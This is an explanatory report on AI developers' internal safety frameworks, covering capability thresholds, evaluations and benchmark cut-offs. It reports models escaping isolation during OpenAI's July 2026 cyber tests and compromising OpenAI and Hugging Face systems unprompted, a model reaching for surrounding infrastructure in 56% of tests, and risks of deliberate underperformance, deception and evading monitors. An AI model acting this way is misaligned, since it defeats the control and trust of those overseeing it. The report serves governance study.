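# AI developers' internal safety standards: capability thresholds, vulnerability handling and audits

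## What developers' internal safety standards are and how they arose

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own safety rules. These rules cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which protections must be in place before the company trains, uses or sells it, who decides whether to proceed, and what outsiders get to see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework. Such documents are generally called safety frameworks. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day is called a frontier developer, or "developer" for short.

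Most frameworks focus on severe harm. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Developers usually worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, or that it could escape its developer's control.

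### The three stages of a model's life

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The division matters because harm can arise at each stage for different reasons.

A model can pose risks even during research, when the developer is training and testing it and nobody outside the company can use it yet. Anthropic recognized this in 2023, when it separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. A thief could steal the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), or the model could escape during internal use.

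An incident in July 2026 came close to the escape that Anthropic had described. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of its models' hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had instructed them to target it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, adds that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release, so a safety rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

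According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives further reasons for strict control during research. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them in larger set-ups than any customer would, such as the 10,000 AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line.) Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

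Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff use the model for real work, outside the isolated research environment. At OpenAI, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because a mistake or hostile action by the model can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the risk from misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their developer did not intend) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

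After public release, a model has far more users, and more varied ones, and some will try to make it do harm. Developers change their protections in response. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. After release, it relies more on the model's training, filters that block dangerous requests, and investigations of suspicious accounts.

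### The basic terms

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of such tests that lets a developer compare one model with the next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic used both on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research tasks, and ran uplift trials, which test how much access to the model helps novices with a dangerous task.

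Red-teaming means attacking a model or its protections to find weaknesses before others do. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended it alongside evaluations. Benchmarks produce numbers that other testers can easily reproduce, while a red team acts as an adversary and looks for ways to compromise or misuse the system.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Some safeguards change the model itself. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes filtering the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous skill. Other safeguards operate outside the model. OpenAI uses both kinds. It trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files and networks it can access, uses filters to block dangerous requests or actions, and monitors the model so that staff can intervene. If one safeguard fails, another may still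 stop the harm or at least raise an alarm.

A developer's safety framework specifies which safeguards a model needs, given its test results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) define it as a corporate policy that sets out how a company manages risk and justifies why its practices keep the risk acceptable. They expect it to have four components: finding the risks, analysing them against a stated tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process through clear roles and independent checks. The central mechanism is a rule of the form "if the model can do this, we must have that protection in place". The "if" condition is called a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability.

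### Internal standards, laws and technical standards

AI developers write their own internal safety standards, choose the thresholds in them and can rewrite those thresholds. Laws are different because a legislature makes them and a public authority can penalise those who break them. Internal standards and law now overlap, since California law requires large developers to publish a framework and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places a similar duty on companies that sign it.

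OpenAI documents its internal safety standards separately from its legal compliance. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its internal practice, including the parts that go further than the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the internal document may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The company's own rules could therefore cover a model that the law does not.

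Technical standards come from standards bodies and apply to many kinds of organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation governs its use of AI. A hospital or bank can adopt it as readily as an AI laboratory, and an outside certifier can check that the organisation meets the requirements. In the same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Both documents deal with sound process, and neither specifies a level of biological or hacking ability at which a developer must stop training a model. Developers' safety frameworks are meant to fill that gap, though they may still draw in part on technical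 standards. In 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to align the oversight of its security programme with ISO 27001, an information security standard (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These cover matters like honesty, tone and which requests to decline. Risks can move between a safety framework and these rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework counted persuasion among the catastrophic risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it and left it to the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning with OpenAI's tools, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion therefore no longer triggered the framework's thresholds and reviews.

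### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. It had already tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In September of that year it published METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), crediting much of the thinking to the researcher Paul Christiano. A responsible scaling policy, in this proposal, specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under which conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. METR wanted five things in every policy:

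- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue
- the protections the developer needs in the meantime
- evaluations that catch early warning signs
- a response if a model passes the limits, including a readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer keeps to the policy

A rule to halt when tests found dangerous abilities was attractive because people who disagreed about the danger could agree on it. Those who expected catastrophe would get a halt as soon as the tests found such abilities, and those who thought the fear premature could carry on until then. The argument depends on tests that work, and METR conceded that the science of testing was very new and might not provide reliable warnings without constant false alarms.

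METR also raised the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones pressed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. This meets the objection, but it makes the rule weakest when competition is most intense. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It revised its text a month later, after readers worried that it would seem to offer these policies as a good substitute for regulation.

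Anthropic's first policy, which ARC Evals helped to write, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that set precautions for handling dangerous microbes in US laboratories. Level 1 covered models with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. It compared this method to "building the airplane while flying it", since nobody had yet built the systems that the higher levels would describe. It also committed to pausing whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe.

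OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. Only models that scored medium or below after safeguards could be deployed, and only those that scored high or below could be developed further. The vocabulary was new, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged the structure similar to the ARC Evals outline.

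Governments then turned a few companies' practice into a general expectation. Britain and South Korea arranged the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework, define the risks it would find intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies.

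Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not in that count, although they had agreed to publish by early 2025. They are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

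### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve documents and found nine recurring elements. One is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or extra training. Without it, a test can make a model look safer than it is.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
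| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
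| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements that METR looks for, while Cohere's contains four. Every developer's policy covers safeguards, accountability and updates, and the fewest cover elicitation and halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI name conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development, which leaves the research stage less protected. The counts are generous because METR includes stated intentions as well as firm promises. They describe the policies in late 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026.

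The documents also overlap in the dangers they cover. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make AI advance too fast for anyone to keep it safe.

### One model from first test to release

Suppose OpenAI is training a model called Model M. A reader can use OpenAI's papers to follow a single model through most of the process. The names of the documents differ between companies, and Anthropic, for instance, now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together.

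Training takes place under constant monitoring in an environment without internet access. The first safety document belongs to this stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration, so Model M's file may fall short of it.

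Testers then examine Model M in the three areas that OpenAI has tracked since 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They record their findings in a Capabilities Report. If the testers find that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, it has reached the level OpenAI calls High. The company must then secure the model appropriately during development and have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI would also need safeguards during development, even if it had no plan to release the model.

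Before OpenAI employees can use Model M in their daily work, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. Testers check whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and they replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how it tends to behave. They also check how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving, which is easier when a model writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. If Model M passes, OpenAI adds the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that the public version will have, and staff begin to use it.

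For the public release, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's safety leaders, reads it together with the Capabilities Report and assesses the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place (the residual risk). The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

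Meanwhile, OpenAI runs automated attacks against Model M and reviews the alerts from the model's months of internal use. It also brings in outside testers if the model is among the most capable. When it releases the model, OpenAI publishes a system card that reports the results of the safety tests. Investigators then search for misuse across user accounts, and OpenAI has committed to reassessing the safeguards if new evidence emerges.

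## Capability thresholds: how a danger level is defined

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help a person do, that would make severe harm considerably more likely. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. The developer therefore first judges what the model can do without safeguards, then decides what safeguards it needs.

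A usable threshold has to specify who is acting (a novice, an expert or the model alone), what they could achieve, how much the model contributes, and what the developer compares that contribution with. Changing any of these can affect whether the same model reaches the threshold.

### Scores, risk limits and compute limits

A benchmark score is evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the company's automated tests as proxies, meaning that a poor result can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good result does not establish that the model has it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI also relied on expert assessments before it placed Astra at the Critical level.

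A risk threshold is a tolerated probability of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. OpenAI states the size of the harm but not the probability it would accept. The *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The top biological and cyber capability levels have nearly the same wording in both documents, so OpenAI cannot have calculated them from the harm figures. Anthropic defined catastrophe with numbers in 2023 but now uses the word in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats as one example.

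A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Lawmakers use it to define which models a law covers, and a developer can know the figure before running any tests. But it is a weak guide to what the finished model can do. Anthropic has used compute to schedule tests, with a policy from October 2024 of running a full assessment after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware.

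### OpenAI's levels and tiers

OpenAI rates an ability High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. Where a table cell lists two conditions, meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
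| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets; or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Without a person guiding it, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist; or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

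"Hardened" means strengthened against attack. A flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

These wordings date from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but it was still using the 2025 wording when it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September.

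The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers instead of two levels. For cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording and Tier 2 closely follows High. The cyber version of Tier 2 adds that the help goes to small organisations. Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond public sources. In cybersecurity, it can also cover models that give material help with an active operation, as long as the methods are already known.

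OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 1, a model deceives only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to. At Tier 2, it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement.

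### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI treats as one of its three main dangers.

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. OpenAI's High level requires only help with creating the threat, so a model that helped with production but not deployment could reach OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

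Anthropic's higher threshold is for novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it enables such a team to do work, from design through to deployment, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Whether a model crosses the misalignment threshold depends partly on where people use it. The model must have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, and its users must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could be below this threshold in a public chat service and above it inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors.

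Anthropic's evaluations for automated research concentrate on AI development. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress also meets the threshold. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and to think it likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

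Anthropic needed several attempts to write that definition. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1, in April, it specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. Version 3.2, later that month, changed the rules for outside review but not the thresholds. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat Anthropic was worried about. In version 3.4, Anthropic returned to the automated research threshold and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

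### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. It argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing before release.

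Another of Google DeepMind's levels covers models that could accelerate AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. Flynn and colleagues warn that people might misuse such a model, and that it might act in ways nobody directed while helping to build other models.

In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. These levels give the company early warning before a model reaches the Critical level, which is useful if safeguards take months to build.

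### Hard cases

OpenAI's first Critical condition for cybersecurity is narrow. Taken literally, it excludes a model that can attack only systems with known flaws, one that needs an expert to guide it, and one that can break into only a single well-defended product. It also excludes a model that could break into thousands of poorly defended hospitals, so such a model might rate only High even though the damage might be enormous.

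OpenAI does not define "many" or "critical" in the phrase "many hardened critical systems". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the expert assessments used a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These are important targets because flaws in widely used software can expose many machines, but two products are a small sample. OpenAI's public summary refers to "many well-protected systems", omitting "critical". OpenAI was cautious in treating Astra as Critical, but a developer that wanted to avoid the label could use the same undefined words to argue that it had tested too few systems.

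Both cyber conditions also measure what a model is able to do, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI gave its older model GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment, without production safeguards. In 56% of tests, Sol tried to reach surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Astra never did this, but it is rated Critical and Sol only High because Astra is the more capable hacker. These ratings are correct under the framework, but a higher level does not necessarily mean that a model behaves worse.

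To "double the rate of progress" is to fit two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9-fold. Because the gains multiply, two such years in one would give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

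Version 3.4 addresses a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate but AI tools restored it. AI would be doubling the speed of research, but overall progress would not accelerate. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might well continue at a steady rate. That makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement. It is less reassuring about human oversight, since researchers would already depend heavily on models. The misalignment threshold, or the condition about replacing research staff, would have to cover that problem.

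OpenAI's equivalent threshold is progress at five times the 2024 speed. This multiple isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's doubling because the baselines differ. If progress speeds up for reasons unrelated to AI, Anthropic's baseline, the expected rate, rises too, while OpenAI's stays at the 2024 rate.

A threshold defined as "uplift to a novice" also depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic gives no baseline year for its lower weapons threshold.

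Comparing models against a fixed date keeps gradual increases in capability from going unnoticed. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to add much. A fixed date is less useful for judging what one release changes, because a model may give far more help than anything from 2021 but hardly more than a rival's public model. Anthropic treats the risk a release adds separately, as "marginal risk", and its policy calls for acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms even if it adds little to what others already offer.

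Both companies use "novice" to mean people with some relevant technical background, so neither threshold describes what a complete layperson could do.

### The premises behind if-then rules

If-then rules, which tie each capability level to safeguards, protect people only if the developer can name the dangers in advance, detect them before they do harm, and have safeguards ready in time.

OpenAI's list of dangers has had some success. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, well before models approached such capabilities. When Astra arrived, OpenAI already had a written description to judge it against. OpenAI selects dangers by asking whether there is a plausible route to harm, whether tests can measure the ability, and whether the harm would be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either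 immediate or impossible to remedy.

A list of thresholds omits any danger the developer failed to imagine. It also omits dangers that lack a good test, because they do not meet the measurability criterion. OpenAI keeps a second list for some of these cases, including models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards. Developers can also name the wrong danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protection if a model could copy itself and survive independently. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify that protection, and made it a prompt for further testing instead.

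Defenders can reply that developers revise their lists, as Anthropic did when it reworded its thresholds three times between April and July 2026. This is a reasonable answer as long as revision keeps pace with the models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in August that its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

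The weaker premise is that tests can detect when a model has crossed a threshold. A test shows what a model did on one occasion, and better prompts or tools may later bring out more. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. A capable model might also underperform on purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but warned that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

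A developer can act before it has complete evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so with Astra on 7 August, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. A developer can also build in a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a sixfold buffer of computing power, to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin.

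Testing for a dangerous capability can also cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident in July, the harm came from tests meant to measure the models' hacking ability. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so was not monitoring it. To detect a danger before it does harm, a developer therefore needs containment strong enough for a model whose abilities it does not yet know.

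Some thresholds are also met late by design. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up counts only after it has lasted several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the time a new generation of models would take at that speed, so three months would produce about three generations before the condition applied. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Anthropic, by contrast, can act on acceleration that it only expects.

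The last premise is that safeguards will be ready. OpenAI had not specified in its framework which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. Astra reached the threshold before that work was finished. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its protections, and by 1 September judged them sufficient for release. Supporters of thresholds can fairly say that the rule gave OpenAI the time it needed, but critics can answer that OpenAI had to design its safeguards under commercial pressure and then decide for itself that they were good enough.

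For self-improvement, a few weeks may not be enough. In a September post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning AI that improves itself without human researchers. OpenAI set its High level partly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety work needed for Critical. An early milestone helps if the problem needs more effort and investment, but it cannot guarantee a solution to an unsolved research problem.

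Anthropic now places less weight on planning safeguards in advance. In version 3.4, it says it cannot yet be highly specific about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be needed. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This avoids committing to a bad list of controls years ahead, but it gives outsiders less to check developers against. Anthropic also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

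### Could a number replace the description?

A quantitative threshold is attractive because it would connect a model's level of ability to the amount of harm people are prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues look for a framework to state this tolerance.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a tolerated level of harm could be turned into a capability threshold. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model. If the model raises that chance to 10 in 1,000, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 50 × (0.010 − 0.001) = 0.45 a year. If society tolerates only 0.05 extra successful attacks a year, the model can raise each group's chance by no more than 1 in 1,000, to 2 in 1,000. The capability threshold would then be "doubles a group's chance of success", and a developer could design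 trials to test for it.

The weakness of this method is that some of its inputs are guesses. Trials on harmless substitute tasks can give some idea of how much a model helps, but they can't show how many groups will try. If the true number is 500, the permitted increase falls to a tenth. A precise threshold could therefore suggest that the developer knows more than it does. Qualitative thresholds also rely on these guesses, because a developer that calls some level of help "significant" has implicitly judged how many people would use it and what they would do.

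OpenAI already estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it does not publish a maximum probability that it would accept. Publishing one would not require better forecasting, because the limit is a decision about how much risk to accept. A published limit would let outsiders see when OpenAI's own estimate exceeded it, even if they doubted the estimate.

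In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of numerical limit. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss.

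According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1, as if the model were choosing between that many equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The proposal's main advantage over a list of dangers is that developers could agree to stop at a certain loss without first naming what might go wrong there.

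Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. If a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000, its loss per token is 1.0 when the passage is divided into 1,000 tokens and 0.8 when it is divided into 1,250, even though the model's ability is the same. Supporters of the proposal replied that developers could easily adjust for this. Developers would also need a common test, since each company currently measures its models on its own code.

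A more basic problem is that perplexity describes a model before its later training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI in December with figures for two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them as equal. Kaplan warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Pachocki mentioned other measurements, which could cover later training, but the proposal does not specify them.

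In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thought most alternative measures would be easier to game. Stein-Perlman also objected to any limit on the capability of trained models, because companies would keep finding better algorithms while staying below it. He preferred a cap on computing power. Such a cap would slow research as well as training, but it is even less directly tied to any particular danger than perplexity is.

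## How test results are turned into a verdict on a threshold

Directly testing whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon would be dangerous and illegal, so developers rely on indirect evidence. They work out how an attack might unfold and where most attackers would get stuck, then write harmless tasks that require the same skills. They decide what score would be worrying and try to get the model to perform at its best. Experts investigate further, and the developer weighs all the evidence to reach a verdict.

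### From threat model to cut-off score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how this works for biology. At OpenAI's High level, the threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how) concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. OpenAI assumes that such a person mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down. It therefore tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. This is a proxy task, meaning a harmless task that requires a skill the dangerous task also requires.

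Each test has a cut-off score, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold. For the High level, the cut-offs are based on human experts' scores. In virology, for example, 36 experts took a test written by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and scored 22.1% on average. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

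| Test for the High level | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. In the last column, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions and a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. This gives a cautious upper estimate. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and passed the cut-off only because those refusals were counted as correct. If it had answered half of those 16 correctly, it would have scored about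 77%, just short of the cut-off.

In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio instead left refused questions out of the count. That assumes the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered. For the Critical level, OpenAI can reduce the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

The cut-offs for the Critical level in biology have less evidence to support them, because OpenAI has no expert scores to base them on for tasks such as predicting which mutations will appear in an evolving virus. For three of its four tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting these cut-offs is difficult. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests. It came closest when predicting how well altered virus shells would package their genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. A cut-off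 of 0.5 would have reversed that result, so the verdict depends partly on an informed guess about where to set the cut-off.

### What low and high scores mean

A low score on a proxy task, which tests a skill that an attack requires, can rule out a danger, but a high score cannot prove it. A model that lacks the skill cannot supply it to an attacker. If the model has the skill, the attack might still fail for other reasons, such as a lack of materials or equipment.

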